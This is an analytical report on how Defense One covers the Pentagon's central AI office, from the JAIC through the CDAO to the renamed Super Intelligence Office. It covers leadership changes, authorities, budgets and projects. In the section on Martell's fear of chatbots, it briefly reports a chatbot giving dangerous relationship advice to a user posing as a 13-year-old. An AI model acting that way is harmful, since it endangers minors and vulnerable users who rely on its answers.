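# Defense One's coverage of the Pentagon's central AI office and its leaders, from the JAIC to the Super Intelligence Office

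## Defense One and the office it reports on

Defense One is an American online trade publication that covers defense policy, business and technology. It regularly reports on the Pentagon's central office for artificial intelligence. The Defense Department created the office in June 2018 as the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), combined it with the Pentagon's data and digital teams in 2022 to form the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), and renamed it the Super Intelligence Office (SIO) on November 13, 2026. Each body took over the work of the one before, so the three can be treated as one continuing office. Its main job has been adoption, meaning the regular use of AI tools by military and civilian staff, as opposed to trials and prototypes.

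### The publication and its owner

Atlantic Media, a Washington publishing company, launched Defense One in the summer of 2013. In *Welcome to Defense One*, executive editor Kevin Baron (2013) promised daily news and analysis for national security leaders and the professionals around them, with a separate section for opinion. In 2015 a small newsroom of eight full-time editorial staff produced three or four original pieces a day, according to Digiday's *Atlantic Media takes a page from Quartz with Defense One*, and the site also republished articles from its sister titles. It sold advertising to companies such as the weapons maker Northrop Grumman and relied on live events to distinguish itself from older rivals. The site had a modest audience of about 600,000 visitors a month by its own count, but an advertising executive told Digiday that marketers in this field want "just a few people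 who can affect legislation or regulation."

In March 2020, the private equity firm Growth Catalyst Partners took a controlling stake in the whole group of government-focused titles, which included Government Executive and the technology site Nextgov. Atlantic Media's owner, David Bradley, kept a board seat and an investment, according to GovExec's *Growth Catalyst Partners Acquires Significant Stake in Government Executive Media Group* (2020).

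The group, now called GovExec, offers companies that sell to government data on agencies' priorities and buying behavior, and tracks more than 40,000 open contracting opportunities. A firm bidding for work from the Pentagon's AI office may therefore be both a Defense One reader and a GovExec client. Frank Konkel, editor-in-chief of all the group's titles since 2024, took on a second role as executive vice president for strategy in February 2026, and GovExec (2026) said that Konkel would help shape its plans for growth. These ties don't prove that a contractor ever influenced a story, but they do show that the stories are largely for people who work with the office or hope to sell to it.

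However, Defense One was among eight defense newsrooms that won a 2026 award for editorial integrity for their response to new Pentagon rules on media access (GovExec, 2026). The announcement comes from Defense One's publisher, but the award is from the Neal Awards, a long-running competition for the trade press.

The main reporter on this subject is Patrick Tucker, whom Defense One lists as its science and technology editor. According to his GovExec biography, Tucker spent nine years as deputy editor of *The Futurist* before taking the job, and he wrote a 2014 book about a world where machines anticipate people's behavior.

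### From Project Maven to the Super Intelligence Office

The office grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to find objects in drone video and other imagery with machine learning. The military was collecting far more footage than its analysts could watch. Maven's software searched it for a particular kind of truck, person or object and alerted an analyst, who then decided what to do, including whether the find mattered for targeting. After the technology site Gizmodo revealed that Google was the Pentagon's private-sector partner, Google employees pressed the company to leave the project, and it announced that it would not renew the contract. Tucker (2018) told this history in *Project Maven Overseer Will Lead Pentagon's New AI Center*, the article that named the JAIC's first director. Inside Defense later reported that Google's exit had also raised concern that technology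 companies in general would refuse to work with the Pentagon on AI.

Maven became the Pentagon's model for the JAIC. Dana Deasy, the department's chief information officer, told Congress in December 2018 that the project had produced a first set of data, tools and infrastructure, along with templates for buying and testing AI. C4ISRNET, another defense trade publication, reported his testimony and put the JAIC's staff at about 35. Maven continued, and the Maven Smart System, command and intelligence software that Palantir built as an outgrowth of the project, now sits within the office.

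| Name of the office | Chief | In post |
|---|---|---|
| JAIC, June 2018 to June 2022 | Lt. Gen. Jack Shanahan | December 2018 to mid-2020 |
| | Nand Mulchandani (acting) | From mid-2020 |
| | Lt. Gen. Michael Groen | In post by November 24, 2020 |
| CDAO, fully operating from June 1, 2022 | Craig Martell | June 2022 to April 2024 |
| | Radha Plumb | April 2024 to January 2025 |
| | Douglas Matty | April to December 2025 |
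| | Andrew Mapes (acting) | December 2025 to January 2026 |
| | Cameron Stanley | From January 2026 |
| SIO, since November 13, 2026 | Cameron Stanley | Continuing |

Two men named Shanahan appear in the early record. Jack Shanahan was the Air Force general who ran Project Maven and then the JAIC. Patrick Shanahan was the deputy secretary, the Pentagon's second-ranking civilian, who signed the JAIC's founding memo. In testimony to the Senate Armed Services Committee (2019), Jack Shanahan said Patrick Shanahan had told Deasy to set up the center.

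Official biographies and other outlets supply most of these dates. The U.S. Air Force's *Lieutenant General John N.T. "Jack" Shanahan* lists him at Maven from April 2017 and at the JAIC from December 2018. When he stepped down ahead of retirement, Inside Defense reported that Mulchandani, the center's chief technology officer, would fill in until the Senate confirmed another three-star officer. Groen's dates are the least certain in the table. A DefenseScoop photograph shows him briefing the press as director on November 24, 2020, so he had started by then.

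The CDAO reached full operation on June 1, 2022, and Martell was three days into the job on June 8, according to U.S. Air Force's *Digital Transformation, AI Important in Keeping Battlefield Edge, Leaders Say*. From then on the JAIC no longer operated as a separate body, Defense Daily reported. Martell had run machine learning at Lyft, according to the Department of War's *Craig Martell*. He left in April 2024, according to The Washington Times (2024), and Plumb arrived that same month, according to Clark (2024) in *DOD's AI Chief Aims to Build on Long Strides*. Plumb stayed until the end of the Biden administration, according to DefenseScoop's *Radha Plumb*.

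Turnover then quickened, and Plumb and Matty each lasted less than a year. Matty took over in April 2025 and left in December for the Golden Dome missile defense program, with Mapes, the principal deputy, standing in, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon AI chief departing to work on Golden Dome effort*. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the appointment of Stanley, who came from Amazon Web Services, on January 12, 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Names Cameron Stanley Next AI Chief*.

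The office's latest name follows from an order President Trump signed in September 2026, which requires federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence." The Pentagon announced its own change on November 13, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). Vincent (2026) pointed out in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that the new name doesn't mark a technical milestone. Researchers normally reserve "superintelligence" for hypothetical systems well beyond human ability. The office has announced no such system, and its existing programs continue.

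### Scoops from unnamed officials

The office has changed leaders so many times that who runs it is often news in itself. For example, on December 14, 2018, Tucker reported that Jack Shanahan would lead the JAIC, citing Pentagon officials who spoke "on background" and "individuals directly familiar with the matter." A reporter may use what an official says on background and describe the official in general terms, but may not print a name. Tucker relied on Brendan McCord's public LinkedIn profile for a smaller point, that McCord would remain the center's chief architect.

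The only named outside source was Paul Scharre, a specialist in autonomous weapons at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. He called Maven "the first serious attempt by DOD to cut through the bureaucratic red tape" and get AI tools to troops quickly. He described the JAIC as an expansion of that work from a project into an institution.

C4ISRNET then reported that multiple officials had confirmed the appointment and that Defense One had reported it first. This supports Defense One's account better than a rewrite of its story would have, because C4ISRNET belongs to a different publisher and made its own inquiries, though it may have reached the same officials. The Air Force's biography later confirmed the appointment. C4ISRNET also reported that Deasy had been leading the center until then, which Defense One had left out. The appointment therefore moved day-to-day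 control from the department's chief information officer to a general whose last project had put AI into the field.

The scoop was right, and it was early, but it offers much less evidence on whether the appointment was a good idea. Defense officials called Maven "a huge success," and the article gives no figure for how often the software found the right truck or missed it. Scharre also praised the choice to C4ISRNET, so someone who followed both outlets would have seen the same supportive expert twice and no skeptic. The line under Tucker's headline presented the job as a reward for Shanahan. That may be fair, but officials pleased with the appointment would also want people to see it that way, and because the article doesn't name them, readers can't weigh their motives.

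The rival site DefenseScoop also relies on unnamed sources. In early January 2026, its *Cameron Stanley emerges as frontrunner to be next Pentagon CDAO* cited three who said Stanley would probably be the next chief, and Hegseth confirmed it within days. Such reporting has since become harder to replace. By late November 2026, the office's website listed only two officials, Stanley and Mapes, and Pentagon spokespersons would not tell Vincent who was running the Maven Smart System. An anonymous source said that the program's director, Army Col. Molly Solsbury, no longer held the post and that several other senior jobs were empty. Outsiders cannot check this against an official list because the office no longer publishes one.

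### Reports from industry events

Much of what Defense One reports from the chiefs comes from their remarks on stage. In May 2023, Martell spoke in Baltimore at TechNet Cyber, a conference run by the defense and technology association AFCEA. Defense One's *The Pentagon's AI Chief Is 'Scared to Death' of ChatGPT* (2023) took its headline from his answer to a question about chatbots. The article also described the audience as a room full of software vendors, many with AI products to sell, so Martell was telling potential suppliers what the Pentagon wanted from them.

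Event reports are easy to check, and Breaking Defense (2023) confirms the "scared to death" quote, which it published the day Martell said it. The conference also put several officials within reach of one reporter, so Defense One could set Martell's alarm beside the calmer view of Lt. Gen. Robert Skinner, head of the agency that runs the Pentagon's networks, who had given a speech partly written by ChatGPT the day before. Skinner's technology chief, Steve Wallace, listed data labeling among the jobs the new AI might do. Martell said that automatic labeling tools "just don't work" and that human experts have to do it. A press release would not have shown two senior technologists in the same department contradicting each other on a specific technical point.

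Stories of this kind rarely include a test of the claims. Martell named better data sharing as his first priority for the military, but the article gives no budget, deadline or measure of progress. Everyone quoted in it on the Pentagon's use of AI worked for the Pentagon. Former chiefs appear at such events too. Defense One's *'All hands on deck' moment in the US-China AI race* (2025) reports that Plumb, three months after leaving office, told a technology summit at Johns Hopkins University that the United States could lose its technological lead to China unless it sped up work on AI. Plumb knew the subject from the inside, but had also spent about nine months running the office meant to speed up that work.

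Defense One also organizes events, and it promotes its Tech Summit as a gathering of more than 300 people, including senior Pentagon officials and program executives. It has some reason to stay on good terms with these people because it wants them to speak at its events. It is hard to tell from the stories alone whether this has ever softened its coverage of the office.

### Stories shared with sister titles

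Some Defense One articles originate on other sites in its group. On July 8, 2026, Nextgov ran Edward Graham's (2026) interview with Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, under the headline *Seizing the digital advantage at DOD*. Defense One ran the same interview as *'Shifting gears away from being just a policy shop'*. Both versions show the same publication time, but the code of the Defense One page identifies Nextgov's as the original. Nextgov's summary described an office turning from back-room policy work into a "forward-leaning strategic unit," while Defense One's focused on cybersecurity and the warfighter, which suits a military readership.

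Sharing lets a small newsroom offer its readers a long interview that it did not have to arrange. Davies's position is also relevant to the AI office, since the JAIC began under the chief information officer. But the format lets the official describe the job in the official's own terms, and a question-and-answer piece has less room than a reported article for a second source who remembers things differently. Anyone using the coverage as evidence could also mistake an interview that appears on both Nextgov and Defense One for two reports, when it is a single report by one reporter under one editor-in-chief. C4ISRNET's December 2018 story, by contrast, was an independent second report.

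## Where the office gets its authority and money

Deputy secretaries of defense have set most of the office's powers by memo, and Congress has added a few by law. A deputy secretary can reverse a predecessor's memo, as Steve Feinberg did in August 2025, but cannot repeal a law. A search for Defense One's reports on these changes found only its December 2018 article on Jack Shanahan's appointment, so the rest of this section relies on official documents and other outlets.

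### The founding memo of 2018

In October 2016 the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers, urged the Pentagon to set up "a centralized, focused, well-resourced organization" for applied AI research, according to GovAI's *JAIC*. But Defense One called Bob Work, the deputy secretary at the time, the JAIC's "real originator." In Breaking Defense's *Joint Artificial Intelligence Center Created Under DoD CIO*, Work credited the board with the recommendation and wished the department had acted on it sooner.

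The center could easily have been placed under the under secretary for research and engineering, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. Doubleday (2018) reported in *Pentagon to establish Joint Artificial Intelligence Center* that Michael Griffin, who held that post in April 2018, said his organization was considering how to structure it. But on June 27 Patrick Shanahan signed a memo that put the JAIC under Deasy, the chief information officer. Griffin would continue to promote new AI technology, but he had no clear role in the center. Larry Lewis, an analyst at the research organization CNA, told Breaking Defense that the Pentagon would have to work out his role over time.

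Patrick Shanahan's memo required the armed services and defense agencies to "coordinate" with Deasy on any AI initiative that cost more than $15 million a year. They could proceed with cheaper ones on their own. For comparison, Google's first Project Maven contract was worth $9 million. The memo also gave Deasy 30 days to propose a list of National Mission Initiatives, large AI projects on problems that several services shared, with Maven as the first. The center was to start on them within 90 days.

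The memo therefore let the center see the largest projects and run a few of its own, but gave it no control over anyone else's money. Tucker described a broader role in Defense One, writing that the JAIC would coordinate AI research across the department and "has a hand in everything the Pentagon creates related to AI." A contractor who relied on that sentence might have thought the center had to approve the services' AI projects, when a service could start a $10 million project without consulting it.

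### RAND's diagnosis and the power to sign contracts

Congress soon asked for an assessment of how ready the department was to use AI, and Jack Shanahan hired the research organization RAND to write it. RAND interviewed 102 people between April and August 2019, most of them Pentagon officials, and found widespread confusion about what the JAIC was for and how it connected to the services. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon AI Efforts Disorganized* (2019) reports that RAND concluded the department was right to create a central body but had failed to give it the "visibility, authorities, and resource commitments" it needed.

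RAND suggested that Congress give the JAIC legal power over AI budgets and personnel in the four services. This would have been a large change, because Congress had recently been returning control over purchases to the service chiefs. As a fallback that needed no new law, RAND proposed that each service strengthen its own AI organization and send its head to a council that the JAIC's director would chair but not control.

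Breaking Defense cautioned that the study was commissioned by the director who stood to gain from its main recommendation, and that RAND was not known for challenging the premises of the Pentagon's questions. That is a fair reason to discount the recommendation somewhat. The evidence that the department couldn't track its AI spending, and so couldn't coordinate it, is harder to discount. The public version of the study identified only $15 million of spending specifically on AI, about 0.002 percent of the defense budget, because the department didn't separate out AI that was part of a weapon, a cloud contract or a software package.

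In October 2019, Deputy Secretary David Norquist made the JAIC's director the senior official for coordinating AI development, a change that came too late for RAND to take into account. Even after that, the center could offer the military services only "guidance."

Jack Shanahan made a narrower request in May 2020, when he said the JAIC needed its own contracting authority within two years, according to *Lt. Gen. Jack Shanahan* (Edwards, 2020). The center could not award contracts itself and usually went through the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency, or the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology. Lindsey Sheppard of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told C4ISRNET (2020) that an office could have a military need and a good product to meet it and still wait years for a contract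 it could use.

Congress granted the request in the defense policy act for fiscal 2021, which it passed over President Trump's veto, as Arms Control Today's *U.S. Emerging Technologies Gain Support* (2021) recounts. The conditions are in U.S. Congress' *FY2021 NDAA, Division A, Title VII, Section 808*:

- The director could commit no more than $75 million a year to new contracts, from fiscal 2021 through 2025.
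- The defense secretary had to give the center at least 10 full-time staff for this work, drawn from people the department already employed.
- The center's new acquisition executive remained subordinate to the under secretary for acquisition on purchasing matters.
- The authority to sign new contracts would end on October 1, 2025, although existing contracts could continue.

Groen, by then the director, told Roll Call (2021) that the authority would let the center work with small companies as well as large defense contractors. The under secretary for acquisition did not confer it until August 31, 2021, in a memo.

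Another part of the same act, U.S. Congress' *FY2021 NDAA, Division A, Title II, Subtitle C* (2021), moved the JAIC out from under the chief information officer and had its director report to the deputy secretary "without intervening authority." Congress also told the defense secretary to issue rules letting the director find, use and share the services' data and AI models. No earlier measure had come as close to making the services help the center.

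Congress did not adopt RAND's main recommendation. Neither provision gave the director any say over the services' budgets or staff. The direct reporting line to the deputy secretary was also limited to two years, after which it would continue only if the deputy secretary decided to keep it and notified Congress.

### The merger of 2022

By late 2021 the Pentagon had several young technology offices that answered to different officials. The JAIC answered to the deputy secretary. The Defense Digital Service, a team that builds software quickly for urgent problems, answered to the defense secretary. The chief data officer, who set the rules for managing data, answered to the chief information officer. On December 8, Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks ordered that all three come under a new chief digital and artificial intelligence officer. In a memo on February 1, 2022, she added Advana, a data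 analysis platform developed in the comptroller's office.

In Breaking Defense's *Pentagon creates new overseer for innovation* (2021), a senior defense official said the new post was needed because AI depends on data and software, but separate offices handled each, and the department could not see where their work overlapped or left gaps. The official wanted the offices to build a common set of tools and denied that the post was another layer of bureaucracy. The Pentagon later gave a second reason in its announcement *DoD Announces Dr. Craig Martell as Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer*, saying the CDAO would raise AI strategy and policy to the level of the secretary and deputy secretary.

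Defense One's sister site Nextgov covered the order in *DOD to Hire First-Ever Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer* (2021), which reported that the new chief would answer directly to Hicks. Congress had created this reporting line for the JAIC a year earlier, and the merger extended it to a larger organization with more kinds of work.

In the Department of Defense's *Initial Operating Capability of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer* (2022), Hicks listed the powers the chief inherited. The chief would lead the department's policy on data and AI, and could use special hiring rules and the JAIC's contracting authority, subject to its existing limits. The chief also had a right to access all the department's data. If a Pentagon regulation got in the way of a digital project, the chief could ask for a waiver. The official responsible for the regulation had to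 reply by a deadline but could refuse.

The merger was also legally incomplete, because a 2019 law required the chief data officer to report through the chief information officer. The CDAO took over the chief data officer's staff, but the chief data officer still formally reported to the chief information officer. Hicks told the new office to draft a change in the law. By the time it reached full operation in June 2022, the CDAO had hired nearly a dozen senior leaders, according to FedScoop's *Pentagon announces new leadership for chief digital, AI office*.

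Hicks had given the chief more staff, a wider remit, and the right to see what the services were doing with data. But none of the inherited powers she listed would force a service to spend its own money on a tool the CDAO recommended.

### What the office has cost

Public figures for the office's budget are incomplete, and some conflict. In June 2018 the Pentagon told Congress that the JAIC would cost an estimated $1.7 billion over several years, Futurism reported. By the time the White House proposed a budget for fiscal 2020, which began in October 2019, the center had received less than $90 million. The department had expected to need $414 million for that year and asked for about half, according to FedScoop's *White House looks to fund DOD's Joint AI Center*.

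The Defense Information Systems Agency's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019) lists the official request for the JAIC as $208.8 million. The request is in that agency's budget because the agency, which runs the Pentagon's networks, had taken over the center's funding from the chief information officer. Inside Defense reported $268 million, in a story on the Pentagon's overview of the same budget. Both outlets put the request for AI across the whole department at $927 million, so the JAIC's share was 23 percent by the official figure or 29 percent by Inside Defense's.

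None of these sources explains the $59 million difference. The official document covers only research, development and testing, so the larger figure may include running costs from another account. It may also include help for the services' own projects, which Inside Defense mentioned in the same sentence. The safer figure to quote is $208.8 million, as long as it is described as research money.

The agency's long-range plan set aside $34.1 million a year for the JAIC from 2021 through 2024. But according to Roll Call, the Pentagon requested $290.7 million for the JAIC for fiscal 2021, more than eight times as much, out of $841 million for AI overall. Klare (2020), in *Pentagon Invests in AI, Issues Principles*, gave $800 million for the JAIC and Project Maven together. Klare and Roll Call were probably counting different things, because otherwise only $41 million would have been left for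 every other AI project in the department.

Budget figures for the CDAO are even scarcer. Dataconomy (2022), drawing on an interview Martell gave to Breaking Defense, put the office's fiscal 2023 funding at roughly $600 million. That would be about double the JAIC's 2021 request, but the CDAO had more to pay for, including Advana. A search found no later request for the office itself. The $13.4 billion that MeriTalk reported for fiscal 2026 is for autonomy and AI systems across the whole department, including drones, so it is not the CDAO's budget.

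### The move to research and engineering

On August 14, 2025, Feinberg placed the CDAO under Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, effective immediately. He gave Michael 60 days to write an AI strategy for the department, three months to suggest changes to the charter that sets out the CDAO's powers, and 120 days to recommend what to do with Advana and the Maven Smart System, which the CDAO ran. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon moves AI office under R&D, raising fears it's 'demoting AI'* gives these deadlines.

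*Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* (Plumb and Horowitz, 2025) makes the fullest case against the move. Plumb is the CDAO's former chief, and Michael Horowitz is a former Pentagon official who worked on emerging technology. They argue that the military's main difficulty is adoption. Companies already sell useful AI, but the Pentagon keeps running promising trials that never spread. Hicks had made the CDAO the equal of the research office and the chief information officer so that it could get stalled prototypes into use. Under the research office, they argue, the CDAO's tools would look like experiments, and its projects would have to pass through the slow administrative and budget process that had held AI back before.

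Their main example was Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, a program for sharing and acting on data across military commands. The program had been widely criticized, but under the CDAO it produced a first working version in 18 months and was in use around the world six months later. They credited this partly to direct work between troops, engineers and senior Pentagon leaders. It is a good example of what the old arrangement could do, but it comes from a former chief describing her own office's program. It also can't show how the program would have fared under a different boss.

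Jack Shanahan, by then retired, was more worried about how the force would interpret the move. He told Breaking Defense that moving an office away from the deputy secretary signals that "This isn't a priority." He was also concerned that Feinberg's memo did not mention the CDAO's ties to the combatant commands, the headquarters that run operations around the world and had been testing the office's tools. Another former official, who asked not to be named, thought the change could be healthy if it meant that AI had become a normal part of the department's business, but doubted that a research organization was the place to deploy it quickly. Horowitz said the move could succeed if the services were already adopting AI fast enough to do without a powerful central office.

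In the Pentagon's first reply, a defense official promised that the change would "not create additional review layers" and would link AI work "from laboratory to battlefield." CDAO (2025) likewise said that it would speed up the department's use of AI. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) presented both sides but called the move "an effective demotion."

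The DIU had once reported to the under secretary for research and engineering, which senior officials reportedly said had "impeded its influence." Congress then required the DIU's director to report directly to the defense secretary. The Research Service suggested that Congress could do the same for the CDAO, whose guaranteed line to the deputy secretary had been only temporary. But even a permanent law may not settle whom the CDAO answers to. Under Hegseth's later reforms, described in the Department of War's *Overhaul of the DoW's Innovation Ecosystem*, the DIU is "operationally aligned" under Michael as well.

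Andrew Mapes, the CDAO's acting principal deputy, answered the critics after some months under the new arrangement. In Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026), he said the move had made AI "more prominent" and let the office act faster, for instance because it no longer had to maintain its own business office. He listed GenAI.mil, the department's platform for generative AI tools, among the projects the office had already rolled out. Mapes was defending his own superiors' decision, and a saving on administration doesn't address Shanahan's point about access to the top.

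Hegseth's orders of January 2026 are better evidence for Mapes's side. Hegseth told the CDAO to define measures of how fast its main projects were reaching users and to report on them at least monthly, according to Air University. He also set up a team in research and engineering, Michael's organization, to remove obstacles to AI. The team could waive any requirement not set by law and take disputes to the deputy secretary, AI Spectrum India reported. In 2022 the CDAO's chief could only ask for such waivers, and the new power to grant them went to Michael's organization.

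Michael's office still had no control over the services' budgets. On February 5, 2026, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended giving it the authority to certify the services' research and development budgets, meaning to review them and judge whether they are adequate. The services objected that this would add a burdensome layer of bureaucracy, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GAO*. RAND had identified a similar problem in 2019 but wanted the AI office itself to have the power.

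### The new name in 2026

The office got a new logo, web address and social media accounts along with its new name in November 2026. Stanley said the department had "moved beyond experimental prototypes." Some experts found the term "super intelligence" more aspirational than accurate, according to Terrill (2026) in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*.

The announcement, as Newsroom America carried it, included no new money, no new power over the services and no change of boss. Companies that had answered the CDAO's solicitations did not have to start again, and Advana, now called the War Data Platform, stayed with the office. Trump's order on terminology leaves existing AI regulations as they were, since changing them would take legislation, Vincent reported. In the 2021 act, Congress defined the JAIC to include "any successor to such Center," so any part of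 that law still in force applies to the SIO too.

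## What the chiefs built and what they warned against

Because the office could rarely make the military services use its tools, each chief had to decide what to offer them. Jack Shanahan began with individual projects. Craig Martell concentrated on data, Radha Plumb on contracts that let many companies build on that data, and Cameron Stanley on commercial AI for the whole department. Martell warned in 2023 that people would trust AI too much, while Stanley said in 2026 that the greater risk was continuing to work the old way.

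### Jack Shanahan's projects and the ethics principles

Shanahan (2019) told senators in *Artificial Intelligence Initiatives* that the JAIC had two kinds of project. The center itself ran one kind, the multi-service National Mission Initiatives, with specialists on loan from across the department. One of these initiatives aimed to predict when aircraft would need maintenance. The center started with the Army's H-60 helicopters, partly because there was already enough data on them to train an algorithm. Another initiative reused tools from Project Maven to help federal agencies respond to wildfires and hurricanes.

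Component Mission Initiatives each dealt with the needs of a single service or agency, which ran the project while the JAIC helped with money, shared software and advice. Most of these initiatives were still ideas in March 2019, when suicide prevention was one of the subjects under discussion.

The early projects were mostly far from combat, but Nextgov's *The Pentagon is looking for an AI ethicist* reported that the JAIC's biggest effort for fiscal 2020 would be "maneuver and fires," which included developing targets and shortening the time between spotting one and shooting at it. In August 2019 Shanahan told reporters that he wanted to hire an ethicist to work alongside the Pentagon's lawyers. He said ethical questions had not come up every day at Maven because its software only found and tracked objects, with "no weapons involved in that." But Google's employees had protested partly over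 its possible use in lethal systems.

Shanahan denied that Google's exit had prompted the hire, but accepted that the Pentagon needed to explain its use of AI more clearly. He thought AI might reduce the mistakes people make in combat, including those that kill civilians. Patrick Lin, an ethicist at California Polytechnic State University, told the trade publication FCW that the public had no guarantee of how the Pentagon would use a system, even one it had built to an ethical specification.

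On February 18, 2020, Tucker (2020), in *Pentagon to Adopt Detailed Principles for Using AI*, reported that the department would soon adopt ethics rules that closely followed a draft from the Defense Innovation Board. His sources were unnamed officials. Six days later Shanahan and Dana Deasy, the chief information officer, announced the rules, and the official account confirmed that they were based on the board's recommendations. Tucker also quoted Michael Horowitz, then a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, who said the rules' effect would depend on what the Pentagon invested in and how AI researchers viewed its actions.

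The five principles cover combat and other uses alike. Lopez (2020), in *DOD adopts 5 principles of artificial intelligence ethics*, sets them out in full; in brief, they are:

- Responsible: staff use appropriate judgment and care, and remain responsible for the AI they develop, deploy and use.
- Equitable: the department takes deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias.
- Traceable: the people who work with a system understand it well enough, and its methods, data sources and documentation are open to audit.
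- Reliable: each system has explicit, well-defined uses, and the department tests it for those uses throughout its life.
- Governable: systems can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and people can switch off one that misbehaves.

The reliability principle suits a tool that forecasts helicopter repairs, because the tool has one job and engineers can test how well it performs. The principle is much harder to apply to a chatbot like the one the department gave its staff five years later, which can respond to almost any question.

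Michael Groen, the next permanent director, put more of the JAIC's effort into tools the services could use to build their own AI. The center had already started on the Joint Common Foundation, a cloud platform for sharing data, software libraries and development tools. A search found no Defense One report on Groen's change of direction.

### Martell's "scaffolding" and his fear of chatbots

Martell took the idea of shared tools further. In December 2022, two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, he told a conference that the CDAO had first seen its job as producing tools for building AI models. It would now build "the scaffolding that goes around the model," starting with good data, Defense News reported. He was convinced that most people who asked for AI wanted "a really good dashboard that just tells them where their stuff is."

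In May 2023, Martell told the Baltimore conference that he was "scared to death" of how people might use chatbots. His main fear, Defense One reported, was "that we trust it too much" when the companies had not built in the right safeguards and users could not validate the answers. Chatbots write so fluently that readers tend to treat them as an authority even when they are wrong. Martell thought this fluency would also make them an excellent tool for foreign disinformation aimed at Americans. He also said that chatbots lack a human sense of context, citing one that gave dangerous relationship advice to Aza Raskin, who was posing as a 13-year-old.

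He asked the vendors in the room to help with part of this. "Don't just sell us the generation," he said. "Work on detection." He wanted people to be able to tell machine-written material from human work.

His doubts about automatic data labeling concerned an earlier step, when someone marks examples for a model to learn from. His first priority was to share data better, both between commands and across levels of classification. He said the combatant commands first needed to better understand what data they had, what they lacked and what they ought to share.

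Lt. Gen. Skinner told reporters the same day that he was "not scared generally about it." He thought the department would find it challenging to use AI correctly but could do it, and he wanted the issue handled at the national level. His views and Martell's were closer than the headline suggests. Martell did not necessarily oppose AI even in very high-stakes work. He worried that because the tool was so easy to use, people would skip the work of training and monitoring it. "Every model ever built is already stale, by the time you get it," he said, because its training data is old. Defense One put this at the end of the article, so people who read only the beginning could have thought he opposed the technology.

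Three months later Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks set up Task Force Lima to evaluate generative AI, which produces text, images or code, and to recommend how the department should use it. Navy Capt. Xavier Lugo of the CDAO led it. The task force identified 15 uses worth pursuing, from decision support for commanders to software development and cybersecurity, according to Clark in *DOD's Chief AI Officer Launches Rapid Capability Cell, Frontier AI Pilots*. Clark's official account gives no accuracy figures for the models in any of these uses.

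Martell's scaffolding also began to take shape. In CSIS's *Scaling AI-enabled Capabilities at the DOD* (2024), Lugo described a shared data-labeling service that had taken on three projects begun under the JAIC, which were moving to the Marine Corps, the Coast Guard and the Navy. Lugo said that joining the service also let an Army program start labeling 18 months to two years ahead of schedule. The service was voluntary, but its users had to make their data available to the rest of the department.

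The CDAO ran experiments every 90 days to get data moving between commands, whereas normal military exercises take place every 12 to 18 months. Air Force Col. Matthew Strohmeyer, who led the experiments, said at the same event that software engineers sat next to the troops using their tools and heard directly what did not work. Four of these experiments in 2023 led to the first working version of the command-and-control program that Plumb later cited as the CDAO's best example.

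### Plumb's shared data and quick pilots

Plumb said that Martell had left her a "strong technical foundation," according to CSIS's *AI Transformation at the DOD* (2024). She wanted to extend that foundation to more users and make commercial AI easier to buy. Her first big initiative, in spring 2024, was Open DAGIR (Open Data and Applications Government-owned Interoperable Repositories).

Under Open DAGIR, the government owns the data and one company runs the system that connects it. Other companies can add their own applications if the government approves them. Plumb told Breaking Defense that the government also had to own the intermediate processing of the data, such as the rules for sorting and labeling it. Otherwise the department might own all its raw data and still be unable to replace the contractor that knew how to process it.

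The initial award gave Palantir up to $513 million to build planning and data tools for the combatant commands. Plumb said she wanted several providers, but Palantir then ran the data layer, the main application and the marketplace for other companies' applications, according to Breaking Defense's *New Pentagon AI & data chief plans big initiatives for fall*. Palantir's position has since become more secure. In March 2026, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg moved to make the Maven Smart System a program of record, which brings stable funding, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). The government may have the right to switch contractors, but that right is less useful without a realistic alternative.

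In December 2024 Plumb replaced Task Force Lima with the AI Rapid Capabilities Cell, a team that would work with the Defense Innovation Unit to put generative AI into use. It began with four pilots, two for warfighting and two for running the department. It would also set up "sandboxes," places on government networks where staff could test AI safely. Plumb announced $40 million for small companies with new ideas. She also warned that China, Russia, Iran and North Korea were adopting AI faster, and that this threatened national security. She left office the following month, when it was too early to judge the pilots.

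### A chatbot for three million people

While Douglas Matty was chief, the Pentagon signed contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) put them at up to $200 million each, and BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot* put the total at up to $800 million. These figures are maximums, so the department may have spent much less.

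On December 8, 2025, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, described a new approach. He planned to put AI directly in front of some or all of the department's 3 million users and let them learn by using it, according to *An early look at the Pentagon's plan to deliver AI at scale* (Vincent, 2025). He saw "less fear and more excitement" about the technology than when the CDAO began. He also had to rebuild the office's staff, and set aside time every Tuesday for recruiting, after many senior leaders and technical employees left during the administration's cuts to the federal workforce.

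GenAI.mil opened the next day with a single product, a government version of Google's Gemini. It could handle controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret. Some employees doubted at first that the tool was genuine. Posters and an email from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth reassured them, according to an official account published by Joint Base San Antonio.

In January 2026 GenAI.mil became one of seven "pace-setting projects" in Hegseth's AI strategy, each with one accountable leader and a tight schedule. GovWin's *A Wartime Approach to AI* lists them by purpose:

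| Purpose | Projects |
|---|---|
| Warfighting | Swarm Forge, Agent Network, Ender's Foundry |
| Intelligence | Open Arsenal, Project Grant |
| Running the department | GenAI.mil, Enterprise Agents |

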